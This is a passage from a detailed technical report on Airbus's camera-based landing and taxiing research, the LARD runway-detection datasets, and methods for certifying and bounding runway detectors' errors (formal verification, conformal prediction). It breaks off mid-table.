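The final report also notes that nobody had yet certified any image processing for uses on commercial aircraft where a failure could be catastrophic. Replacing a learned runway detector with hand-written rules would therefore not by itself have provided an established route to approval. The partners expected to need new methods for assigning a measurable level of confidence to each output.

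### One pilot, or better help for two

The IMBALS partners presented automatic landing as a step towards airliners with a single pilot. They expected it to reduce workload, ease a pilot shortage and make manufacturers and airlines more competitive. They also argued for automation on safety grounds, noting that 49% of fatal accidents happen during approach and landing and that human error contributes to many of them. That figure does not measure how many accidents automation would prevent, because it excludes landings that pilots rescue after equipment fails. The partners accepted that the benefit depends on the automated system itself being safe enough.

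One interviewee in Horizon Magazine, an EU research publication, recommended trying the technology on cargo aircraft first and spending five to seven years working on any problems before carrying passengers. He feared people would refuse to fly if they sensed companies were cutting corners. Gallas told Wormald that public opinion mattered less than the certification process.

Years of cargo flights could also supply evidence for certification. A hundred aircraft making two landings a day for six years would complete 438,000 landings. If all succeeded and were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about seven in a million, compared with one in ten for thirty ATTOL landings. That bound would still be seven times EASA's limit for touchdown errors.

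In later descriptions of its work, Airbus gave pilots a larger role. Jonathan Rigaud, who led the next demonstrator, Optimate, insisted that pilots would continue to make the decisions, and Airbus described the automation as relieving them of repetitive tasks. Such an assistant is also easier to get approved because the crew can reject its advice, though Airbus did not give that as its reason.

### A cockpit on wheels

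In parallel with DragonFly, Airbus tested related technology in Auto'Mate, a project on automatic in-flight refuelling. UpNext and Airbus Defence and Space combined cameras, lidar and precise satellite positioning to measure one aircraft's position relative to another. Airbus' *Pioneering the future of flight* lists a shared control algorithm and communication between the aircraft as the other main technologies. Airbus considers the components very similar to those for vision-based landing, but a cooperating aircraft can transmit its position to check the camera's measurements, which a runway without radio equipment cannot do.

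Optimate began in late 2023 and focused first on taxiing. In May 2024, Airbus presented the project's test vehicle, an electric truck with a working copy of an A350 cockpit (Airbus, 2024). The truck carried lidar, radar, cameras, GPS, inertial sensors and satellite and 5G links. Two pilots sat at the controls, with a test engineer behind them. A button switched the truck from ordinary road driving to behaving like an aircraft, and the collision avoidance software treated it as if it had the A350's wingspan of 64.7 metres.

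The truck was cheaper to run than an airliner and left test pilots free for other work. It could also join real traffic at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris, where its crew pushed back from gates and followed controllers' instructions. The truck appeared on the controllers' screens as an aircraft or a ground vehicle, depending on the test. Aerospace America reported that the team also tested software that predicted traffic and proposed taxi routes for controllers to choose from.

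Pierre Bizet, one of the truck's pilots, said that automatic taxiing needs positions accurate to a centimetre, while accuracy to within metres is enough to avoid collisions in flight. Rigaud told FlightGlobal (2025) that GPS did not provide enough "robustness and integrity" for taxiing. Integrity here means that users can trust the position or are warned when it is wrong. A GPS position that is accurate on average can still lack integrity, because a reflected or falsified signal can shift it without triggering a warning.

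### Plans and outcomes

In 2024, Airbus expected to demonstrate automated taxiing on an A350-1000 in the last quarter of that year, and to test the truck for thousands of hours. It planned to end the project with a fully automated gate-to-gate mission on the A350.

| Plan | Reported outcome |
|---|---|
| A350 taxi demonstration in late 2024 | Ground tests of an A350 in March 2025, with no published results |
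| Thousands of hours of truck tests | 500 hours on the tarmac by October 2026 |
| Gate-to-gate A350 mission, later scheduled for early 2026 | No confirmed flight |

Two press reports leave it unclear whether the A350 taxied automatically. FlightGlobal reported that A350 ground tests had taken place in real traffic, and Rigaud said the team had put its best concepts and their algorithms into the aircraft. Aerospace America, apparently later the same year, wrote that it was not yet clear whether the taxiing and collision avoidance software would move from the truck to the A350. The team may have tested only some of the functions in March.

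The gate-to-gate mission was also to include a simulated weather diversion, with the crew deciding whether to accept the airport that the system proposed. In its undated overview of UpNext's projects, Airbus wrote that the mission would "eventually be performed", and in June 2026 it still described the mission as the project's future conclusion. Airbus then introduced its closing story of 8 October by announcing that Optimate had reached the end of its test campaign, but did not mention an A350 flight in that introduction. Comoglio (2026), in *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*, summarises the project as 500 hours of ground testing. These announcements do not establish whether the A350 ever flew the mission, so the mission should not count as an achievement of the project.

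The reported hours rose from more than 150 in the 2025 FlightGlobal article to 250 after the Charles de Gaulle trials, and Min's *Airbus at Vivatech* gives a total of over 400 by June 2026. These hours measure effort, but Airbus released nothing showing how well the system performed. After the Charles de Gaulle trials, its representatives declined to share initial results with Aerospace America or to describe how they would measure success. The article is undated, but its references to the project's start and end place it in 2025.

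If the truck had completed all 500 hours without a particular kind of failure, the rule of three would put the rate of that failure below 3/500, or one in 167 hours. Showing that a minor failure occurs less than once in 1,000 hours would take 3,000 hours without one, which Airbus's original plan might have provided. Showing that a major failure stays below its limit of about one in 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours without one.

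The truck cannot test a landing, and it brakes and turns differently from an airliner weighing hundreds of tonnes. Most of what Optimate added therefore concerns taxiing. Its main contribution to vision-based landing is Rigaud's finding about the weaknesses of GPS.

### A second source of position

Airbus returned to the problem of landing in June 2026, when it presented its Vision Landing Application at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. The application uses onboard cameras to analyse features of the runway in real time. Airbus described the goal as an "additional and independent positioning source" to guide the pilots, the aircraft or both, whereas under ATTOL it had aimed to do without ground equipment entirely.

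An additional source is easier to justify because its errors need not reach the autopilot. If the camera and a satellite receiver disagree by more than a set limit, the aircraft can abandon the approach. A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but misses larger errors. If both sources measure the glideslope deviation with independent, normally distributed errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.1, or about 0.14 degrees. A limit of 0.28 degrees would then raise a false alarm in about 5% of comparisons. Doubling the limit would reduce false alarms to fewer than one in 10,000 comparisons, but would let through an error of about 12 metres in height at a distance of 1.2 kilometres.

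When two sources disagree, comparing them also cannot show which is wrong. This is acceptable high on the approach, where the aircraft can climb away, but not for the lowest decision heights, where EASA requires a fail-operational system. A third source would help, since the system could reject the one that disagrees with the other two.

The comparison works only if the sources are independent. Gallas listed high-precision satellite positioning among the components of Airbus's vision systems, along with cameras and lidar. If the software uses the satellite position to choose the runway or narrow its search, a false signal could cause errors in both sources. Airbus has not published a design that shows how it keeps them independent.

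Airbus has not given up the older aim either. In the same June article, it described a move beyond ILS and satellite aids to fully onboard vision, for landing where satellite signals are unavailable or at remote airstrips without ground equipment. If both problems arose at once, the camera would have little to compare itself with except inertial sensors, whose errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.001 metres per second squared in measured acceleration becomes a position error of

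½ × 0.001 × t²,

which is 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. Inertial sensors can therefore bridge a short gap in the camera's view of the runway, but they cannot check its position throughout a long approach. Optimate's quantum sensors, which measure motion more precisely, might extend that time. For a landing at an airfield with neither ILS nor satellite signals, the camera would again be the main source of guidance, and the strictest safety requirements would return.

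These difficulties fit Airbus's assessment that the technology is "far from commercial certification". Gallas mentioned uncertainty about the certification requirements for AI and the time needed to develop hardware and software. Airbus also says its engineers must be able to see every line of code to design functions that an authority can certify. That rule covers the program that runs a neural network, but not the network's weights.

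### From Silicon Valley to Europe

In the June article, Airbus also said it had refocused its main development work in this field on a research organisation in Europe. It said pooling expertise there would help it overcome technical and regulatory barriers. It did not say when the change took place, where the organisation was, or what would happen to Wayfinder, its Silicon Valley team.

Acubed still exists, but with a different emphasis. In Acubed's *A Decade in Flight*, Victoria Coleman describes the centre as an adviser on Airbus's adoption of AI, a place to try out new tools and a link to American start-ups and universities. She also writes that Acubed collected large amounts of data for automated flight, then looked for ways in which data could help airlines run their operations. She mentions automation to support pilots as one result of the centre's first ten years, but does not name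 Wayfinder.

It is therefore unclear whether Airbus closed the team, moved its work to Europe or kept part of it in California, and what happened to the team's almost 23 million images. Airbus researchers, including Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn, were still training networks on a private collection of real approaches in 2026, which suggests that the company was still using at least some such data. Wayfinder collected its images at American airports, so engineers in Europe who inherited them would still have to show that a network trained on them works on European runways.

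## 2022–2026: the public runway datasets built in Toulouse

Airbus has kept its real approach images private, and Ducoffe and colleagues note that Daedalean disclosed neither its networks nor its training data. Outsiders therefore could not reproduce either company's results or compare runway detectors on the same images. Earlier research on detecting runways with deep learning was little help because it used satellite images taken from directly above, which don't show a runway as a landing pilot sees it.

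DEEL's certification group tries out proposed approval methods on example systems. Its first example was ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. In 2022 the group wanted a harder one, but no open dataset for landing by camera existed, according to *LARD 2.0*, a 2025 conference presentation by Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues. Researchers from Airbus, ONERA, IRT Saint Exupéry (a research institute in Toulouse) and the engineering company Scalian therefore made one. Ducoffe and colleagues published it in April 2023 as Landing Approach Runway Detection (LARD).

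### One marked runway, hundreds of images

LARD's synthetic images come from Google Earth Studio, a tool that renders satellite imagery laid over a three-dimensional model of the ground. The researchers mark the four corners of a runway once, by latitude, longitude and altitude. Their software then places a virtual camera at many points in the approach cone and computes where the corners fall in each image, using the same kind of projection that produced Wayfinder's telemetry labels.

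| Part of version 1 | Images | Runways | Airports | Images per runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, for training | 14,433 | 32 | 16 | 451 |
| Synthetic, for testing | 2,221 | 79 | 40 | 28 |
| Real, for testing | 103 | 38 | 36 | 3 |

The number of training images per runway was a compromise. Thousands of images of one runway would be so alike that a network might memorise the runway. A few dozen would leave out unusual combinations of angles, and the researchers would have had to mark many more runways.

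The training images still show very few places. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) point out in *LARD 2.0*, the paper on the second version, that the first version covered only airports with a single runway, so the 32 training runways are presumably 16 strips of tarmac, each counted once per landing direction. They consider the single-runway restriction a significant limitation because airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

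The real images are frames from YouTube landing videos, which the researchers used with permission. They marked the corners by hand, which was slow, so the first release had only 103 of these images. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) give a later count of 1,800 in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*.

If a detector found the runway in 90% of the 103 test images, its true rate could plausibly be between 84% and 96%, even if every image were an independent trial. If each runway counted as only one trial, the range would be roughly 80% to 100%. The videos also did not include the aircraft's position or a description of the camera, so researchers cannot use them to check a computed position for errors.

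### From landing limits to image requirements

Cappi and colleagues used LARD to work out how a team could show that a dataset suits an operational design domain (ODD). They followed the draft standard of the joint committee G-34/WG-114, which calls for data quality requirements, meaning checkable conditions on the images.

| Requirement | Meaning | Evidence for LARD |
|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | The images come from a source that suits the task | Visual comparison with a real landing; a proper check left to future work |
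| Completeness | The images cover the whole ODD | Aircraft positions spread through the approach cone, airports around the world |
| Representativeness | Each property has the specified range and distribution | Similar distributions in the training and test images |
| Accuracy | Labels are correct and unambiguous | Automatic projection of the runway corners |

Before anyone can check the images, the limits on the landing have to become limits on what the camera sees. The first version's approach cone lets the aircraft be 4 degrees to one side of the centreline and point 10 degrees away from the runway's direction. The aiming point can then lie up to 14 degrees from the direction the camera faces. For the 2,448-pixel camera of the earlier examples, with its focal length of 2,120 pixels, its greatest distance from the middle of the image is

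2,120 × tan 14° = 529 pixels,

if the wings are level. The edge of the image is 1,224 pixels from the middle. A program can check that no image exceeds the 529-pixel limit and that the images fill the band inside it.

Cappi and colleagues similarly plotted where the centres of the runways fell. In both the training and test images, the centres were spread evenly around the middle, but in the real images they tended towards the bottom right, apparently because the cameras were in the cockpit. They also found few images in which the runway looked large, which could make a detector perform worse close to the ground.

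These comparisons assume that the test images represent the ODD. Nearly all of those images came from the same software and the same approach cone as the training images, so the similarity shows that the software worked consistently, not that either set resembles the approaches airliners fly.

The requirement that image sources be suitable had the largest effect on the design. Google Earth Studio cannot render bad weather or realistic night scenes, so Cappi and colleagues accepted this limit and narrowed the ODD to clear daylight. Normally the ODD is based on the operation and determines what data are needed, but here the available images determined part of the ODD. Adding Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can vary weather and light, later made the restriction unnecessary. The harder part of the requirement, showing that synthetic images are close enough to what a real camera records, remained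 unresolved.

Numerical ranges also leave out what makes something a runway. Cappi and colleagues therefore asked which visible features a person relies on to recognise one. Some are essential, such as the four-sided shape, a clear border and the main markings. Others help but may be absent, such as a control tower or tyre marks, and some, such as the colour of the surrounding fields, should not matter. If a network depends on the colour of the fields, the engineers have to change the training data or retrain it. Cappi and colleagues also list features that rule out a runway, such as cars or a motorway's central barrier. The method works poorly at long range, where the markings disappear and a straight stretch of motorway can have the same shape and border as a runway.

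Meeting all four requirements would not ensure that every image inside the ODD resembles the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) treats leaving the ODD and differing from the training data as separate threats. For example, a runway surrounded by red soil on a clear day is inside LARD's ODD but may look unlike every runway in the training data.

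### Version 2: more airports and five sources of images

For the second version, the team started with the world's 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 with good enough imagery. It also revised the approach cone.

| Limit | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 5,600 to 150 m before the aiming point | 6,000 to 280 m before the threshold |
| Sideways angle | ±4° | ±3° |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
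| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to 5° |
| Yaw | ±10° | ±24°, then ±18.5° from 2,500 m |
| Roll | ±10° | ±30°, then ±15° from 4,500 m and ±10° from 2,500 m |

Only the sideways limit of the new cone is tighter, although Bougacha and colleagues describe the cone as a whole that way. The range of path angles more than doubled, and the aircraft is allowed to bank and turn much further, presumably because it may still be lining up with the runway when it is far away.

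The new end point removes a conflict with the ODD's requirement that the whole runway be in view. The aiming point is 300 metres beyond the threshold, so the old cone, as defined, continued until the aircraft was about 150 metres past the threshold, where the near corners of the runway would be behind the camera. The new cone ends while the aircraft is still about 31 metres up on a 3-degree path, so it leaves out the flare and touchdown.

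For every runway, the software picks ten random camera positions in each of the three distance bands, then renders the view from each position with five different tools.

| Source | How it shows the ground | Images, 2025 count |
|---|---|---|
| Google Earth Studio | Satellite imagery with 3D buildings | 22,762 |
| ArcGIS | Flat satellite imagery over terrain | 21,863 |
| Bing Maps | Flat satellite imagery over terrain | 18,125 |
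| X-Plane | Flight simulator scenery | 25,550 |
| Microsoft Flight Simulator | Flight simulator scenery | 26,959 |

The counts from Pagetti and colleagues add up to 115,259, while the 2026 paper gives about 110,000. With close to 980 runways, the plan would have produced nearly 30,000 images per source. The team discarded images in which the camera was inside a hill, the runway markings were missing, or the runway surface was implausibly uneven.

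The images are less varied than the total suggests, because they come from fewer than 30,000 distinct camera positions, most of them rendered several times. The figure of 980 runways also appears to count each landing direction separately. But the test of generalisation is much better than before. The team reserved half the airports for testing, leaving about 130 for training, compared with 16 before, and no test runway appears in the training images. DEEL's download page, *LARD_V2*, offers the dataset under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use.

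### Finding the corners again for each source

Using several sources made the labels harder to get right. An open database lists the corners of runways worldwide, but its positions are typically a few metres off. The five tools are also inconsistent with one another, because they use different terrain models and align their images differently. In a version 2 image, a 5-metre sideways error moves a corner by less than a pixel at 6 kilometres, but by 16 pixels at 280 metres.

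Bougacha and colleagues therefore located the corners separately for each source. They placed a virtual camera at a fixed height above each threshold, pointing straight down, and removed pictures in which the runway or its threshold markings were not visible. They then marked the threshold stripes by hand in 500 images and trained a detector to find them in the rest. The lower corners of the detected box are the corners of the runway. Reversing the usual camera formula converts their pixel positions into positions on the ground:

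X = u · Z / f and Y = v · Z / f,

where Z is the camera's height. With the version 2 camera 300 metres up, for example, one pixel would cover 34 centimetres.

Bougacha and colleagues call the resulting coordinates highly accurate but don't give a measured error. The method also depends on a learned component, and a constant error in that component's boxes would not lower a detector's test score, as with the tilted camera in the earlier example.

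### A runway seven pixels wide

Version 2 images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover a 60-degree field of view, so the focal length is 512 / tan 30°, or 887 pixels. A runway 45 metres wide at a distance of 6 kilometres therefore spans

887 × 45 / 6,000 = 6.7 pixels.

If software estimated the distance from this width alone, an error of one pixel would change the estimate by about 15%, or 900 metres.

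| Distance | Width of a 45 m runway | Effect of a one-pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 6.7 pixels | 15%, or 900 m |
| 4,500 m | 8.9 pixels | 11%, or 510 m |
| 2,500 m | 16 pixels | 6%, or 160 m |
| 280 m | 143 pixels | 0.7%, or 2 m |

In a real system, a later stage could measure the distance on a more detailed original image. The public images contain no further detail, so they are poorly suited to testing how accurately a system could locate itself at long range.

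The ODD requires striped markings at the threshold, but the stripes are too narrow to check in a distant image. By the same arithmetic, a stripe about 1.8 metres wide covers only a quarter of a pixel at 6 kilometres and doesn't fill a whole pixel until the aircraft is about 1.6 kilometres away. A system would have to use an airport database to check whether the runway has the markings.

### Which runways should the detector report?

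At an airport with parallel runways, the label for a runway depends on where the aircraft is. Suppose an aircraft is 6 kilometres away on the centreline of one runway, and a second runway lies 400 metres to the side. The aircraft is arctan(400/6,000), or 3.8 degrees, off the second runway's centreline, just outside the 3-degree limit of that runway's approach cone. If it drifts 100 metres towards the second runway, the angle falls to 2.9 degrees, and the aircraft is inside both approach cones.

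Small differences between the five sources can also move an aircraft across the boundary. Bougacha and colleagues therefore added a band called the Extended ODD. A runway is in this band if at least one measurement exceeds its normal limit but none exceeds twice its own limit. In the example, the second runway is in the Extended ODD from 6 kilometres to about 3.8 kilometres, where the angle passes 6 degrees.

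The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP), which starts from how well a predicted box overlaps the true one:

overlap = area shared by both boxes / area covered by either box.

For mAP50, a box matches a runway if the overlap is at least 0.5. The evaluation software ranks all boxes by the detector's confidence, highest first. As it works down the list, it records what share of the runways the detector has found (recall) and what share of its boxes are correct (precision). The score is the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1. The stricter metric, called simply mAP, averages this score over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

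Cappi and colleagues want the predicted box to contain the whole runway with a small margin, but a high mAP50 score does not guarantee this. From 6 kilometres away, a runway 3 kilometres long fills a box of about 7 by 16 pixels. A predicted box with a margin of three pixels on every side overlaps the true box by 0.38, so it counts as a miss. A box that cuts off the nearest quarter of the runway, including both near corners, overlaps the true box by 0.75 and counts as correct.

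Near the boundary of the ODD there is another problem. If a detector reports a clearly visible runway that is slightly outside the ODD, ordinary mAP treats the report as a false alarm. Bougacha and colleagues therefore proposed an extended score,

e-mAP = the largest value of mAP(I ∪ J) over all choices of J,

where I is the set of runways inside the ODD and J is any selection of runways in the Extended ODD. Suppose an image shows one runway inside the ODD and one in the band around it. A detector that reports both gets full marks, with the second runway in J, and so does a detector that reports only the first, with J empty.

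They compared two detectors that differed only in which runways counted as targets during training. One learned to find runways inside the ODD, and the other those in the Extended ODD as well. Each cell in the table gives mAP50 followed by mAP.

| Runways counted in the score | Trained on ODD only | Trained on ODD and Extended ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | 0.967 / 0.697 | 0.870 / 0.627 |
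| Inside the ODD and Extended ODD | 0.908 / 0.650 | 0.967 / 0.694 |
| Extended score, e-mAP | 0.965 / 0.688 | 0.969 / 0.698 |

The second detector's lower score inside the ODD, 0.870, mainly reflects penalties for reporting real runways just outside it. The two detectors' e-mAP scores are almost equal. They differ most clearly in the Extended ODD, where the first found 4,632 of 8,178 runways (57%) and the second found 7,808 (95%).

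The published e-mAP values do not quite fit the formula. J may be empty, so e-mAP should never be lower than the ordinary score for runways inside the ODD, but the first detector's e-mAP is 0.688 and its ordinary score is 0.697. There are too many possible selections from 8,178 runways to try them all, so the published calculation probably just added every near-boundary runway the detector had found. The difference is small and doesn't change the comparison.

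e-mAP is too lenient for assessing safety. It decides which answers are correct based on the detector's output, so inconsistency near the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD) doesn't lower the score. But a landing system must detect when it has left its ODD, and if the detector reports extra runways, another component must pick out the one the crew selected.

Both detectors also produced more boxes than there were targets. The first produced 80,002 and the second 100,504, but only 61,788 runways counted as targets in either category. Even if every target had matched a box, the second detector would have had more than 38,000 left over. Bougacha and colleagues do not say how many of the extra boxes were duplicates, marked runways further outside the ODD, or marked objects that were not runways.

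### Training on one simulator and testing on another

With the same approaches from five sources, the team could test whether a detector learns what runways look like or only how one program draws them. It trained eleven detectors of the same design: one on each source, one on each combination of four sources, and one on all five.

The detector trained on all five sources did best on average. Among those trained on a single source, the Google Earth Studio detector did best and the X-Plane detector did worst. The X-Plane detector did well on X-Plane images but poorly on all the others, which Bougacha and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the simulator's runway models and textures. Detectors trained on ArcGIS and Bing Maps transferred fairly well to each other's images, since both sources use flat satellite pictures.

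Using all five sources may have helped partly because it provided more images, since the experiment did not hold the number constant. The number of images cannot explain X-Plane's result, because X-Plane supplied more than Google Earth Studio. However, the average favours satellite imagery, which three of the five test sources use.

These results cast some doubt on Wayfinder's early optimism. Airbus had reported, without figures, that a network trained only on synthetic images from X-Plane did surprisingly well on real ones. The LARD experiment does not refute this, because it tested transfer to other synthetic images, and the Wayfinder team had adjusted X-Plane to imitate its own camera. Garcia Rodriguez is more cautious in Acubed's undated article *The Promise of Synthetic Data and Simulation to Accelerate Autonomous Flight*, where he writes that real data is often best but expensive, and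 describes synthetic images as a supplement.

### Real runways by day and night

Chigot and colleagues, from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, directly tested how well training on X-Plane images transfers to real ones. For training, they had 1,000 private images taken in daylight from a camera-equipped aircraft at 19 American airports, and they generated another 10,000 images of 199 airports with X-Plane 12. They tested each detector on 200 daytime and 200 night images, all real, from eight airports absent from the training data.

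They combined real and simulated images in three ways. The simplest was to mix them at random. Another was to use equal numbers of each at every training step. The last kept the equal numbers and added a penalty to the training error,

L = L(detector) + 0.1 · L(alignment),

where the alignment term grows if the network represents a simulated runway differently from a real one. The table gives plain mAP. For the two right-hand columns, half of the simulated images showed night scenes.

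| Training images | Day test, simulated images all daytime | Day test, simulated images half night | Night test, simulated images half night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.152 |
| Simulated only | 0.590 | 0.576 | 0.432 |
| Both, mixed at random | 0.653 | 0.668 | 0.434 |
| Both, equal numbers | 0.640 | 0.647 | 0.420 |
| Both, equal numbers with alignment | 0.637 | 0.675 | 0.438 |

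In daylight, X-Plane images alone did about as well as the real ones, which lends Wayfinder's claim some support. But the real images were easy to match because they were few and looked very alike, and their labels, which came from GPS positions, contained errors. Chigot and colleagues also suggest that their network benefited from earlier training on ordinary photographs. Using both kinds of image improved the score by about 0.06 or more in most cases, so neither kind could fully replace the other.

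The benefit of simulation is clearest in the night results. The network trained only on real daytime images nearly failed, while all the others scored at least 0.42. However, Chigot and colleagues did not report night scores for networks whose simulated images were all in daylight, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the night scenes and how much from having ten times as many images.

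The alignment method had the highest score at night, but its lead of 0.004 is too small to mean much on 200 images from eight airports. Even that network's score fell from 0.675 by day to 0.438 at night. Acubed published no figures showing whether its own day-and-night network, which also trained on real night images, has a similar gap.

### What the public images leave out

Version 2 still covers only clear daylight, although X-Plane and Flight Simulator could supply other conditions. The team kept the restriction so it could compare all five sources, and plans separate image sets with cloud, night lighting and different seasons.

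All the images in version 2 are synthetic, so every published score for it measures performance on rendered runways. Pagetti and colleagues applied a detector trained on all five sources to a real video of a landing at Lanzarote, an airport outside the dataset, but they presented this as a demonstration and gave no score.

The benchmark also tests only how well a detector draws a box around the runway, not the stages that find the corners and compute the aircraft's position. The labels can support work on those stages, and Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, used version 2 to train a network that finds points on the runway. The standard set does not contain whole approaches, because the software picks each camera position at random. Researchers therefore cannot use it to check whether a detector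 loses the runway for several seconds in a row, although they can create image sequences for this by feeding recorded flight paths into the software.

Airbus's private data covers much of what the public datasets lack. The real images that Fritsch and colleagues used include night and varied weather, and were taken from 6 kilometres before the runway threshold to 1 kilometre past it. On average, about 15% of the runway corners in their training images are out of view, whereas Cappi and colleagues excluded images with missing corners from their operational design domain (ODD).

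## 2023–2026: attempts to bound a runway detector's errors

The public datasets let outsiders measure how often a detector finds the runway, but an average over test images does not limit the error on any one new image. Researchers have tried to set such a limit in three ways, and Airbus employees have co-written studies of each. Formal verification proves that no change to the image of a given kind and size can shift the detector's output too far. Conformal prediction widens the predicted box by a margin measured on other images. Runtime monitoring checks each output in flight and rejects any that do not fit the runway's known shape.

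### Proving that small changes cannot move the box

Engineers cannot test every slightly altered version of an image, so formal verification calculates with ranges instead. The software gives each pixel a lowest and a highest value and works out the range of every later number in the network. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.3 and 0.5, the result must lie between 0.3 and 0.9. Repeating this through all the layers gives a range for each edge of the predicted box, and no permitted change to the image can push an edge outside its range.

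These ranges always contain the true values but are often much too wide. If a unit subtracts a from itself, the answer is zero, but range arithmetic gives −0.2 to 0.2 because it allows the two copies of a to take different values. The excess width grows from layer to layer.

In *Verification for Object Detection* (2024), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and ONERA applied the method to the boxes a detector predicts around runways. Existing tools supplied the ranges for each box's four edges. The paper added the final step, which uses those ranges to bound the overlap between the predicted box and the true one.

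Suppose the true box measures 40 by 20 pixels and each predicted edge may be up to 2 pixels off. The smallest possible shared area is 36 × 16, or 576 pixels. Range arithmetic gives a largest possible combined area of 800 + 1,056 − 576, or 1,280 pixels. Dividing the shared area by the combined area gives an overlap of 0.45, so the proof fails because the usual threshold is 0.5. However, no single box has both the smallest shared area and the largest combined area. Cohen and colleagues instead used the fact that the overlap always rises as an edge moves towards its true position, so the worst box must have every edge at one end of its range. Checking those boxes gives a minimum overlap of 0.72, which is high enough for the proof to succeed.

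Cohen and colleagues tested this on 40 synthetic images from LARD, all showing Reykjavik's domestic airport in clear weather from 0.6 to 2 kilometres away. The network took images of 256 by 256 pixels and had only six layers. They call it a toy model, though its layer sizes imply about 17 million weights, nearly all in one layer. The table shows how often they could prove that the overlap would stay at 0.5 or more.

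| Change to the image | Largest change | Proved with range arithmetic for the overlap | Proved with the exact overlap bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate noise in every pixel | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| | 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| | 0.02 | 32.0% | 58.8% |
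| | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The network is the same in both columns, so the difference between them comes entirely from the arithmetic. A failed proof therefore means only that the calculation could not rule out the box moving. Both columns use the tightest of three tools to compute the ranges inside the network. When Cohen and colleagues used plain range arithmetic there as well, they could not prove any box stable.

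The changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, one step of a camera with 256 brightness levels is about 0.004. The noise in the first row is a tenth of a step, too small for such a camera to record. The largest brightness change is two steps, whereas haze or a low sun can change a pixel by dozens of steps. Brightness is easier to handle than noise because a brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, which leaves one unknown instead of almost 200,000.

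The proofs were harder when the aircraft was farther from the runway. On one simulated approach, a brightness change of half a step lowered the guaranteed overlap to 0.34 when the aircraft was far away. Cohen and colleagues suggest adding a safety monitor or training the network to be easier to verify. They leave open how far from the runway a detector should be required to remain stable, and how much overlap that should require.

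### A larger network and sixteen points

In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (2023), Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues had already verified a network for a later stage of the chain. Boeing designed the network to find a runway's four corners and twelve points on its painted markings. It has 75 layers and about 2 million weights, and the researchers believed they were the first to verify such a network of this size.

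Many units in the network either pass on their input or output zero. Where the range allows both, their software analyses the two cases separately, which reduces the excess width but multiplies the computation. They allowed three hours for each problem and required that none of the 16 points move by one pixel or more.

| Change to the image | Largest change | Proved, out of 20 images | Counterexample found | Out of time |
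|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate noise in every pixel | 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Brightness | 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |

On the same scale of 0 to 1, a brightness change of 0.05 is about 13 of the camera's brightness steps, large enough to occur in practice. The four counterexamples at that size are also useful, because each is an altered image on which the network gives a different answer. Kouvaros and colleagues note that a person often cannot tell such images from the originals, and they expect that in service the network will introduce errors into the computed pose.

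Boeing's software shrinks each image from 4,000 pixels wide to 112, so one pixel of the small image spans about 36 pixels across the original. A point can therefore meet the one-pixel requirement and still be poorly located.

Cohen and colleagues tried combining the two sets of results by taking the smaller tolerance at each stage, which for noise is one hundred-millionth. They call this naive, and it would not be a proof for the whole chain. If noise moves the predicted box slightly, the software crops a different part of the image. The next network then receives an input that differs from the original by far more than the noise.

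*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) likewise criticises the Boeing study for verifying the network without the pose calculation and only against very slight changes. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies all the points jointly, whereas earlier methods verified each one separately. The pose depends on how the points move together. Moving all four corners a pixel outwards changes the computed distance, but moving them all a pixel to the left hardly affects it.

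Changes of viewpoint are harder to verify than changes of brightness because they move the runway within the image. To simplify the problem, *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) shrinks LARD's images to 32 by 32 pixels and replaces the box with a yes-or-no answer. Images count as "yes" if the runway covers more than 25 pixels and as "no" if it covers less than one. The experiment excludes images between these limits, although the runway passes through those sizes on every approach.

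*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) treats the network, the choice among candidate runways and the pose calculation as one chain. A proof for a working system has to cover that choice, because a small change in the confidence scores can switch the selection from one runway to another. Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by using a network that outputs a single box.

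### Widening the box by a measured margin

Conformal prediction bounds a detector's error rate over many images but does not prove anything about a single image. It works with any detector without retraining and requires only a set of calibration images that the detector was not trained on.

Suppose there are 39 calibration images. For each one, engineers record how many pixels the true left edge of the runway lies outside the predicted edge, and they sort the 39 errors from smallest to largest. If the next image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of 40 places in the order. The chance that it exceeds the 37th smallest error is therefore at most 3 in 40, or 7.5%. If that 37th error is 6 pixels, the software moves every future left edge outwards by 6 pixels. The same procedure for the other sides might give these results:

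| Side | Predicted edge | Margin | Widened edge |
|---|---|---|---|
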